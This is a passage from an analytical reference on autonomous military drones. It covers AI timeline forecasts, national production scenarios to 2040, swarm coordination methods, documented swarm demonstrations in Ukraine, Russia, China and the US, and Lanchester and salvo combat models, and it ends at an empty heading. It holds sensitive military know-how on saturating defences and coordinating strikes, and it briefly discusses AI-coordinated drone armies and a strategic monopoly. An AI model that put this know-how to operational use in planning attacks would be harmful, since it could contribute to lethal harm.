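The midpoints come from forecasts of AI progress, which differ by about two decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters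 Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. If armies then needed four to six years to test, buy and deploy the resulting software, the midpoint would be around 2034.

The slow curve takes its midpoint from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from June 2026. Its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Using 2050 as the midpoint assumes that armies will not trust most drones to find and strike targets until AI can match skilled professionals in general. The middle curve is simply a compromise between the slow and fast curves.

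The two groups disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. An automated coder only has to write software, while the institute's definition of general AI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's experts expect that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The superforecasters expect this by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' date is close to the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder, although an automated coder would have to replace all of a company's engineers, which is considerably harder.

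Drones may not need either milestone. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small sets of images so that the models can run on cheap chips, and these models already recognise vehicles about a kilometre away in combat. General AI would be hard to fit on a small drone. Davis calculates that an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, would add about 1.5 kilograms with a spare battery and run for roughly ten seconds. An automated coder could still help by writing and updating the small models faster, but it would not solve the shortage of power on board.

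Other obstacles have little to do with AI progress. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left the decision to attack to humans, and Michael says that the United States needs human judgement "at every level". If such rules last, the curve could level off far below 100 per cent.

A shortage of operators could speed up adoption of autonomous systems. According to Emeneker, the US Army and Marine Corps each train only "dozens" of drone operators a year, although they need thousands. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Chinese state-owned company CETC says one person can direct 96 of its drones. The evidence is a state television video, so the claim is a better guide to what the company hopes to sell than to what Chinese units can do.

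### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below cover small attack drones and start in 2027. The inputs for Russia and Ukraine are different because both are producing at wartime rates, which could fall sharply after a peace agreement.

| Country | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 100,000 a year, no growth | 300,000, growing 10% a year | 500,000, growing 20% a year |
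| China | 500,000, no growth | 1 million, growing 10% a year | 2 million, growing 20% a year |
| Russia | 730,000, no growth | 3.65 million, no growth | 7.3 million, growing 10% a year, at war |
| Ukraine | 1 million, no growth | 5 million, no growth | 10 million, growing 10% a year, at war |

For the United States, the low case continues the average pace of the Drone Dominance Program, which aims for 200,000 drones in about two years. In the high case, the Army reaches its target of a million drones in two years. Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China* attributes that target to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll.

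China's baseline has the weakest evidence. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reports that a representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese arms company, claimed the company had a government order for almost a million drones and was turning other customers away. No independent source has confirmed the claim. The middle case treats the order as one year's production, and the low case spreads it over two years. The high case uses 2 million drones, which TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) gives as the typical estimate of China's total drone output, most of it civilian.

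Syrskyi says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. He was citing Ukrainian military intelligence, which has reasons to emphasise the threat. The middle case assumes that peace cuts this number to a half, and the low case assumes that peace cuts it to a tenth. Ukraine's cases apply the same cuts to the 10 million drones a year that Zelensky claims. Its high case ends near the 30 million that TechRadar says some Ukrainian officials have suggested.

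The Russian figures exclude long-range drones. Russia's 2026 order for these exceeds 100,000, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). Adding them would raise Russia's total by less than 2 per cent, but they cost much more. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

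In every peacetime case, half the stock is retired each year. In the two wartime cases, drones stay in the stock for three months on average, so the stock equals a quarter of annual production. The autonomy share is 10 per cent in the low cases, 50 per cent in the middle cases and 98 per cent in the high cases.

**This reference's own arithmetic, not a prediction**

| Country and case | Production in 2040 | Stock at end of 2040 | Autonomous drones in stock |
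| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, low | 100,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| United States, middle | 1.0 million | 1.9 million | 950,000 |
| United States, high | 5.3 million | 9.2 million | 9.0 million |
| China, low | 500,000 | 1.0 million | 100,000 |
| China, middle | 3.5 million | 6.3 million | 3.2 million |
| China, high | 21 million | 37 million | 36 million |
| Russia, low | 730,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
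| Russia, middle | 3.7 million | 7.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Russia, high | 25 million | 6.3 million | 6.2 million |
| Ukraine, low | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 200,000 |
| Ukraine, middle | 5.0 million | 10 million | 5.0 million |
| Ukraine, high | 35 million | 8.6 million | 8.5 million |

The American total for autonomous drones is 450 times as large in the high case as in the low case. The country with the largest stock also changes, from Ukraine in the middle case to China in the high case. In the low case, the American stock would be less than half what Michael says it is today.

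Ukraine makes seven times as many drones in the high case as in the peaceful middle case, but its stock is smaller because it is at war and uses drones almost as fast as they arrive. A country's stock could therefore grow very quickly after a ceasefire if its factories kept running. In Ukraine's high case, three months without losses would double the stock.

The extremes are less likely than they look, because each combines several unusually low or high inputs. Outcomes could still fall outside them. China, for example, could far exceed its high case if it mobilised its civilian factories for war.

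### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the American middle case, which gives 950,000 autonomous drones in 2040, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Autonomous drones in stock, 2040 | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in production | 0% to 40% a year | 300,000 to 18.5 million | 62 |
| Autonomy share in 2040 | 10% to 98% | 190,000 to 1.9 million | 10 |
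| Production in 2027 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 320,000 to 1.6 million | 5 |
| Share of stock retired each year | 90% to 25% | 570,000 to 1.6 million | 3 |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 0 to 5 million | 950,000 in both cases | 1 |

Growth ranks first mainly because its range extends to 40 per cent. If the range stopped at 20 per cent, growth would change the result by a factor of nine, slightly less than the autonomy share would. For a budget analyst who considers 40 per cent impossible, the two matter about equally.

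War changes several inputs at once, so it does not fit into a single row. If the United States began using 10,000 drones a day at the end of 2040, the middle case's stock of 1.9 million would run out in about nine months if production continued at the 2040 rate. The war would probably also lead Congress to pay for much more production, so the stock could recover later.

The table also treats autonomy and growth as independent, which they may not be. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of a drone strike from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. An army with a fixed number of targets would need only about a sixth as many drones, and the American stock in the middle case could fall from 1.9 million to about 330,000 without loss of striking power. But autonomy also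 makes each hit cheaper, so more targets become worth attacking. If that effect is stronger, autonomy will increase the number of drones that armies buy, as in Jevons's paradox.

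## How machines coordinate, and what has been demonstrated

Drones that coordinate autonomously must avoid hitting one another, agree on a picture of their surroundings, divide tasks and regroup when some of them drop out, all without a person directing each machine. Robotics researchers have published methods for each of these, many of them decades old, but the methods work best in small groups with good radio links. The best-documented groups used in combat usually have three drones and at most eight. Claims of groups of 100 or more come from tests that only the organisers have described.

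### Avoiding collisions

To avoid a collision, a drone needs only the position and velocity of nearby machines. In a 1987 computer model of flocking birds, Craig Reynolds gave each bird three rules: keep clear of close neighbours, match their direction and stay near them. The birds formed a lifelike flock without a leader. In later methods for robots, each robot predicts where its neighbours will be in the next few seconds and chooses a velocity that keeps clear of them all.

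These methods fail when position data is wrong or late. If two drones fly towards each other at 20 metres per second each, the gap between them shrinks by 40 metres every second, so a measurement of the gap that is half a second old is off by 20 metres. The drones can also swerve to the same side unless they share a rule about which way to turn.

Collision avoidance by itself achieves little else. A group could avoid every crash and still send all its members to the same place.

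### Agreeing on a shared picture

For a shared picture, each drone has to pass on what it sensed, where and when. One standard method is repeated averaging, in which every drone moves its estimate part of the way towards its neighbours' estimates:

new estimate = own estimate + ε × (sum of the differences between each neighbour's estimate and its own)

The fraction ε sets the size of the step. Suppose three drones in a line estimate the distance to a bridge as 90, 100 and 110 metres, and only adjacent drones can communicate. If ε is one third, their estimates after one round are 93.3, 100 and 106.7 metres. After ten rounds, all three are within 20 centimetres of 100 metres, although the two outer drones never exchanged a message.

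Averaging gives a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. If one drone's broken sensor always reports 500 metres, the others will gradually converge on 500. Groups can also count the same object or report twice. Two drones with slightly different position errors may report one truck as two, and a report that returns to its sender through another drone can look like independent confirmation.

A harder problem arises when radio contact breaks and a group of drones splits, say into 60 and 40. If both parts keep making decisions, they may make conflicting ones. If only the majority may decide, the other 40 have to wait or follow old instructions. Computer scientists have proved that no design can guarantee both consistent decisions and continued operation in both parts during such a split.

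Bates and Quick propose coordinating drones with a method used in data centres, where many computers regularly synchronise their records and any of them can fail without stopping the rest. They argue that better AI on each drone would not produce a reliable shared picture, because very intelligent machines can still disagree about the situation. All 25 US Army officers and civilian officials they interviewed blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of such a picture, but Bates and Quick argue that more bandwidth would only connect drones to a distant server, which an enemy could cut off.

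### Dividing the tasks

If ten drones each pick one of ten areas to search at random, an average of three or four areas will get no drone. The simplest remedy is a fixed order. When Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, is fired in salvoes, the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article reprinted from The Economist. A fixed order needs very little communication, but it cannot account for which machine is best placed for each job.

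In central assignment, every drone reports its position and condition to one computer, which works out the best match of drones to tasks and sends back orders. The calculation is easy if each drone does one task. A method that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955 lets an ordinary computer match 1,000 drones to 1,000 tasks within seconds. Getting fresh reports from all 1,000 drones and sending orders back is harder. If the central computer or its radio fails, the drones have only their last orders.

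An auction spreads the decision across the group. Each drone calculates its own cost for a task, such as minutes of flying time, and broadcasts it as a bid, and the lowest bidder takes the task. The drones need to share bids but not everything behind them. Here two drones have to search two fields:

| | North field | South field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone A | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Drone B | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

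In a simple auction, drone A wins the north field because its one-minute flight there is the lowest bid for either field. Drone B must then fly nine minutes to the south field, for a total of ten minutes. A central computer would swap the two assignments and reduce the total to four minutes. Auctions with several rounds of bidding can get close to the central computer's result, but the drones must send many more messages.

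Auctions still work after the loss of any one machine, but they fail in other ways. If the group splits, each half may award the same task to one of its own drones. A faulty drone that always bids too low can win tasks it cannot do, and the problem is worse if every drone has the same software fault.

### Regrouping after losses

A group of drones can reassign a lost drone's task only if it can detect the loss. Each drone usually sends a short signal at regular intervals. If one drone's signals stop, the others cannot distinguish a crash from a jammed radio.

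Suppose each drone signals once a second and the group treats it as lost after three missed signals in a row. If one signal in five fails at random, three in a row will fail 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). At any moment, a group of 100 would be treating about one healthy drone as lost. If half the signals fail, the number rises to 12 or 13. The group could wait longer before reassigning a task, but then the tasks of crashed drones would go undone for longer. Real jamming is harder to handle because it tends to silence many neighbouring drones at once.

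### Why scale is hard

If every machine in a group of n has a direct link to every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links. Each of the n machines links to n − 1 others, and halving n(n − 1) avoids counting each link twice.

| Machines | Direct links |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 25 | 300 |
| 200 | 19,900 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |

Going from three drones to 25 multiplies the number of links between them by 100. The table somewhat overstates the radio traffic, since one broadcast can reach many drones at once. But drones on the same channel have to take turns. If each broadcast lasts a thousandth of a second, ten drones can all update one another 100 times a second, while 1,000 drones can update one another only once a second.

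Local rules avoid most of these links. If about 1,000 drones fly in a square grid and each communicates only with the drones directly beside, ahead and behind, the group needs about 2,000 links. However, messages take longer to cross the group. A message from one corner to the opposite one passes through about 62 links and, at a twentieth of a second per link, arrives about three seconds late. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves about 60 metres in that time. Drones on opposite sides of the grid therefore always have slightly different information.

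Hierarchy is faster but more fragile. A fleet of 1,000 drones could be divided into 100 groups of ten, each with a leader. The 100 leaders would form ten groups, each with a senior leader, and the ten senior leaders would be linked directly to one another. This takes 1,035 links, and no message needs to cross more than five of them. However, losing one senior leader cuts off 99 other drones until a replacement takes over. Leaders also have to summarise what their groups report, so some detail never reaches the rest of the fleet.

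### Jamming, delay and the step from simulation to the field

Ukrainian drone operators and manufacturers described to CSIS the conditions any swarm there would have to work in. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, Ukraine's drone commander at the time, complained that Ukrainian jamming frequently disrupted Ukraine's own drones.

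Operators also face a signal delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Drones that coordinate among themselves do not have to wait for a distant pilot. Short links between neighbouring drones are also harder to jam than a long link to a base, because the signal is stronger at close range. But these links are most vulnerable near a jammer, and the target is often near one.

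Simulations tend to leave much of this out. In a simple one, messages arrive on time, every drone has its exact position, and failures happen one at a time. The field results suggest that these omissions matter. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because larger groups need mesh networks, in which drones relay data for one another.

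### What autonomous navigation adds to hit rates

The most widely quoted evidence for drone autonomy in Ukraine is CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not concern swarms. In most of the systems behind it, a pilot marks the target and software flies only the final approach.

The gain depends on the pilot's skill. From a baseline of 10 to 20 per cent, the software makes success 3.5 to 8 times as likely, although CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software, according to the study, and it would make them 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The software could therefore matter most to an army with many new pilots.

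The figures are estimates from interviews, not results from a trial that used comparable targets and jamming. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software. A strike can also count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable" radius of the target, so a tank counted as hit may be disabled but not destroyed.

Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only what each drone can do alone. Ten drones with this software could all hit the same truck, so the 70 to 80 per cent range is not evidence of a swarm's success rate. No comparable figure appears to exist for how much coordination adds.

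### How many drones one person can direct

Individual autonomy does affect the operator ratio. Robotics researchers estimate the largest number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone + attention it then needs) ÷ attention it needs

If a drone can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, one operator can direct six. To direct 200 drones that each need ten seconds, the operator would have to leave each one alone for about 33 minutes, longer than many small quadcopters can fly. One operator could therefore plausibly direct 200 drones only by giving orders to the whole group, or if the drones need almost no attention. At that ratio, the operator would also have no time to decide on each strike separately.

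Published ratios of drones to operators, such as one soldier controlling 200 drones, often leave out the people who charge the batteries, load the weapons and plan the mission. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain.

### Demonstrations since 2016

None of the demonstrations below appears to have an independent, published result for the removal test, in which some drones are lost and the others have to take over.

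| Demonstration | Machines | Setting | Machines per operator | Coordination, and who describes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | US test range | Not published | Group decisions, formation flying, regrouping; Pentagon |
| OFFSET, 2021 | 130 real, 30 simulated | US urban training site | 160 | Group tasks under one supervisor; contractor |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Not published | Combat | Not published | Unclear |
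| Swarmer, 2024–2025 | Usually 3, at most 8; 25 in tests | Combat | 3 in the usual formation | Scout and bombers split the work; company and a user |
| V2U, 2025 | 7 in one report | Combat | No operator after launch | Priority order, by sight; Ukrainian observers |
| CETC, 2026 | 96 | Television video | 96 | Joint completion of a mission; the company |
| Chinese defence university, 2026 | More than 200 | Test | More than 200 | Formations and division of tasks; state television |
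| Swarm Forge, 2026 | Several | US trial | Several | Attacks in priority order, replacement of losses; software company |
| Pasika, 2026 | Not published | Combat | Several | Shared waiting area; operator picks the targets |

The United States has tested groups of more than 100 drones since 2016. In October of that year, three US Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, over a test range in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for operations in cities. The contractor Raytheon reported that one person had directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones at the programme's last field experiment, in 2021. Both tests took place at American test or training sites, with no enemy trying to defeat the drones. As of 2026, the groups known to have been used in combat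 are still far smaller.

China's largest claim is that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology, which state television showed in January 2026 (Asia Society, 2026). According to NDTV, the broadcaster said that such drones could fly in precise formations and divide reconnaissance and strike tasks by algorithm. Drones can fly in formation by following a script, so only dividing the tasks would make the group a swarm, and the evidence for that is the broadcaster's description. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports a similar claim from engineers at the state-owned company CETC, who say its 96 drones can complete their mission together even with "zero signal". This would be impressive if it means no signal from the operator. If the drones also have no signal between them, they must be following a plan made in advance or watching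 one another.

Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units use, has coordinated fewer drones, but the evidence is much better. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night operation in which the operator set a search area and ordered an attack once the drones had found a target. One drone scouted and plotted the route, and two others decided when to drop their bombs. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times over the previous year, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Tests have used up to 25 drones. These accounts all relay one Wall Street Journal report, so they do not confirm one another.

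Swarmer's operator ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because the one operator directing the three drones is part of a larger team. UNITED24 Media puts that team at three people, compared with nine for a conventional mission. The change from one drone for every three people to one drone per person is still a useful saving for an army short of soldiers.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, using wing colours that mark each drone's place in the order of attack, according to The Straits Times. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. This needs no radio, so jamming cannot stop it, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack too early and mislead the drones behind it. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), Bondar reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts in intercepted V2Us that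 would let an operator control them. She concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that it keeps using the drone despite the civilian casualties it causes.

The evidence that V2Us coordinate is weaker than the evidence that they fly without an operator. When Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone in June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said only that it "may have a swarm capability". Calibre Defence relays a Ukrainian report from May 2025 of seven drones that circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its market. Circling together is consistent with coordination, but drones with the same route and software might do it without coordinating.

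In Pasika, a more modest system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to an agreed area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator told The Economist that it had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. The operator still divides the tasks, so the gain seems to come from having many drones ready at once.

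### American trials and the Drone Dominance Program

In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge, showing several first-person-view drones hitting targets in quick succession. According to The Straits Times, the operator selects a target and software from the American company Auterion carries out the rest of the attack. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Drones would need this ability to pass the removal test, but the promotional video does not count as a test result.

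It is unclear whether the Drone Dominance Program will require anything similar. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit drone maker, announced in February that Phases III and IV "explicitly require" operators to control several drones at once. S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official request to companies for Phase II, lists control of several drones by one person as a feature of particular interest, but not a mandatory one. That feature could mean anything from pairing drones with one controller to true swarming. The request's outline of the two later phases mentions jamming, unscripted missions and faster improvement, but not how many drones each operator must control. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the competition's application page, also omits this from its summary of the Phase III request, which closed on 13 October 2026. The detailed rules may include the requirement, but the clearest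 public statement of it comes from Swarm Defense, which would benefit from it.

The Phase II request includes a ratio of one set of ground equipment, such as controllers and antennas, to every 20 drones delivered. Each drone destroys itself when it strikes, so a team could use up all 20 one at a time. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a team could control 20 drones at once.

The Pentagon has announced that it is developing software that would let one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed systems in several domains, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The report does not describe a completed trial.

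### Why light shows do not prove swarming

Swarm Defense, which grew out of a company that stages drone light shows, says its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. That would be far more drones per operator than anyone has claimed for a military test.

Avoiding collisions is the only one of the four jobs that drones in a light show clearly have to do. They follow planned paths, so they have nothing to agree on or divide. If one fails, the picture can have a gap. The organisers also choose the site, the radio frequencies and the weather they fly in, and nobody is jamming their signals. A light show is good evidence that a company can build, charge, launch and track a great many drones, which operating a swarm would also require.

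### Do true swarms exist yet?

The sceptics' case is strongest for large groups. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had run small experiments but had not fielded drones that communicate, decide and adapt together. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side's AI drones had yet revolutionised the battlefield. Bates and Quick interviewed at least 100 experts and found no true swarm, using a strict standard that excludes any group that depends on a leader or a central controller.

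Developers reply that the systems already work in combat. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says its drones work together and adapt, such as when one runs low on battery. He told the Kyiv Independent that the software had proved itself in "tens of thousands of missions". The officer's unit reported a little over 100 uses, so either many other units use the software or most of those missions were not swarms. Humans still select the targets and authorise the strikes, but the drones can still operate as a swarm by dividing the work among themselves after a person has chosen the target.

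Timing explains part of the disagreement. All three sceptical assessments appeared before the Wall Street Journal's report in September 2025, although the officer's unit had been using the software for about a year by then. Most of the rest comes from differing definitions. Swarmer's three drones share information and split the work, which makes them a small swarm by the ordinary definition. They may not meet Bates and Quick's stricter standard, because it is unclear whether the bombers could find a target if the scout were shot down first.

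The public evidence still supports the sceptics about large swarms. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggested that swarms might have played a role. But several hundred separately piloted drones would have looked much the same from the ground.

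## Why coordination might decide a war

Some generals, strategists and AI developers think that a country with well-coordinated machines could defeat one with many more machines. A few expect one country to gain so great a lead in AI that no other country could resist it. Neither claim has been tested in war, because the groups of machines known to have coordinated in combat are still very small. But simple models of combat can give an idea of how much coordination would help, and against what kind of enemy.

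### The case for a decisive lead

Petraeus and Flanagan argue that the advantage will go to whoever first learns to command autonomous formations, not whoever owns the largest fleet. Their formations would combine air, ground and sea machines in groups the size of a platoon or a battalion, and would keep fighting when jamming cuts them off. Before the attack, the commander would set boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and reasons to abort, instead of approving each strike. For example, the machines might be free to hit armoured vehicles in one corridor but need a person's approval for any target within 500 metres of a school. An enemy who still passed every decision through a staff, a commander and a pilot would react too slowly.

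Petraeus and Flanagan accept that the winner will still need plenty of machines. Their historical evidence is weaker than their argument. They credit the success of the 2007 "surge" in Iraq, which Petraeus commanded, mainly to a new strategy, but nearly 30,000 extra troops arrived with it, so it is hard to know which mattered more. The Pentagon's Replicator programme is more relevant. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds, and Petraeus and Flanagan complain that even this programme focused on buying hardware, not on how the machines would fight together. They made the same criticism of the $54.6 billion budget request in May, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026).

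Swarming is an older idea than today's drones. In a RAND study from 2000, the American strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt described small, scattered units converging on an enemy from several directions, striking and scattering again. They had soldiers in mind as much as machines, and their main requirement was good communication between the units. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) makes a similar case for drones. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather a large force in one place, and he argues that swarms could make attacking practical again if commanders have a clear concept for using them. His examples are Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics, so his argument is about winning particular campaigns, not dominating the world.

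In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by powerful AI and all coordinated across the world by an even more powerful AI. He thinks they "could be an unbeatable army", capable of defeating any military and suppressing dissent at home. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He presents the drone army as a danger to prepare for, not as a forecast.

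Coordination is only part of what would make the army Amodei describes so strong. He also expects AI to design better drones, speed up their manufacture and protect them from jamming. A country with better drones, more of them and better coordination would probably win, but its victory would not show that coordination had decided the war. Billions of drones would also be more than China's civilian factories could make in a year, even according to the doubtful estimate.

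Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, make the broader argument about a lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning that such writers share. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead grows by itself and rivals can no longer catch up. The leading country then uses its AI to invent weapons and automate factories. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and force them to stop their AI programmes. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result a "strategic monopoly" and compare it to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

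The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of their enemies. Drones are also a fairly small part of the argument. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms as one of seven capabilities that advanced AI might provide, alongside others such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Swarms alone would therefore not be enough to create a strategic monopoly, which might be possible even if they performed poorly.

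Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, takes drones just as seriously, but his argument suggests that they could transform war without giving anyone a monopoly. In 2014 he argued that robot swarms would bring more mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. In an article that Arab48 published in Arabic in August 2026, he writes that drones and AI are narrowing America's military lead. The United States was far ahead in stealth and precision weapons, but small states and armed groups can afford drones.

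### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out equations for a battle in which two sides fire at each other continuously. Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

A's losses per minute = B's effectiveness per unit × number of B's units

B's losses follow the same rule with the letters reversed. Solving the two equations together gives the square law, under which the side with the higher fighting strength wins:

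fighting strength = effectiveness per unit × (number of units)²

A larger force fires more shots and also gives each enemy more targets to deal with, so a side outnumbered two to one needs four times the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent. If 200 units fight 100 equally effective ones, the larger side destroys all 100 and has about 173 left (the square root of 200² − 100²).

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, one of the report's examples matches 300 superb robotic fighters against 950 cheaper ones. Each of the 300 is about nine times as lethal, roughly the advantage Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945. Multiplying lethality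 by the square of the number of aircraft gives the superb fighters a strength of 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the cheaper ones 902,500 (950²), so the cheaper fighters win with about 304 left.

ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper side wins "every time", but the margin is thin. That side would lose with fewer than 900 aircraft, and luck matters in a real battle.

The stronger part of RAND's case is about cost. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, the price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 robotic fighters, and each J-20 would need to be 22 times as effective (4.7²) to match them. The RAND researchers think nine times as effective is probably about the most anyone can achieve against a capable enemy.

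These results favour numbers over quality, but they do not involve coordination. Coordination matters because a force's strength depends on the square of the number of units fighting at the same time. Suppose 900 drones that can fire repeatedly meet 700 equally good ones. If all 900 arrive together, they win and about 566 survive. If they arrive in two waves of 450, the 700 destroy both waves and still have about 292 left. But a shared timetable is enough to make drones arrive together, so an ordinary mass attack can gain most of this advantage without a swarm.

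The law also requires every unit to be able to see and shoot the enemy, and to switch to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the old one, so the equations already assume good coordination. If units fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, or fight in a space so narrow that few can reach each other, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. A side outnumbered two to one then needs units only twice as effective to match its enemy. The basic equations also leave out terrain, retreat and reinforcements. They fit one-way attack drones particularly badly, since each drone can strike only once.

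### Hughes's salvo model

Davis thinks drones fit a different model, which Captain Wayne Hughes of the US Navy developed for battles between ships that fire guided missiles. The missiles arrive in groups, or salvoes, and the defenders can shoot some of them down:

units lost = (accurate shots − shots the defence stops) ÷ hits needed to disable one unit

Suppose drones attack ten ships. Each ship can shoot down eight drones in one attack, and two hits disable a ship.

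| Drones arriving together | Shot down | Hits | Ships disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

The ships stop the first 80 drones before needing to reload, and the remaining 20 disable the whole fleet. If the same 100 drones arrived in two waves of 50 and the ships could reload in between, none would get through.

A timetable could again bring the drones in together, but it would not produce the even spread of hits that the table assumes. If 20 drones got past the defences and chose ships at random, some ships would take four hits and others none, and an average of about six of the ten would be disabled. The attackers cannot solve this by assigning targets in advance, because they do not know which drones will get through. A swarm whose drones could see which ships had already taken two hits, and switch to others, might disable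 most of the remaining four, which would be an advantage over a mass attack.

However, coordination decides the outcome only when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If each ship could stop only one drone, 100 drones would disable all ten ships even with careless targeting. If each could stop 20, even the best coordination would not get any drones through.

Davis quotes Hughes's advice to "fire effectively first". A weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if its first salvo overwhelms the defence before the enemy fires. Hughes also found that concentrating strength in a few large ships is dangerous because a single salvo can destroy them all.

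Davis combines the two models. At long range, where both sides can find and hit each other, Hughes's model applies and armies should spread out. Once an army has suppressed the enemy's drones near an objective, Lanchester's law applies and the army should concentrate quickly, seize the objective and spread out again. A force that can gather and scatter faster than its enemy would have an advantage in both phases, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt had much the same ability in mind.

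Against a single target, though, coordination may be unnecessary. Davis estimates that one pilot, flying one drone at a time, can attack an American M1A2 tank six times before the tank gets close enough to shoot back. Even if each attack has only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47 to 74 per cent.

### What dividing the targets is worth

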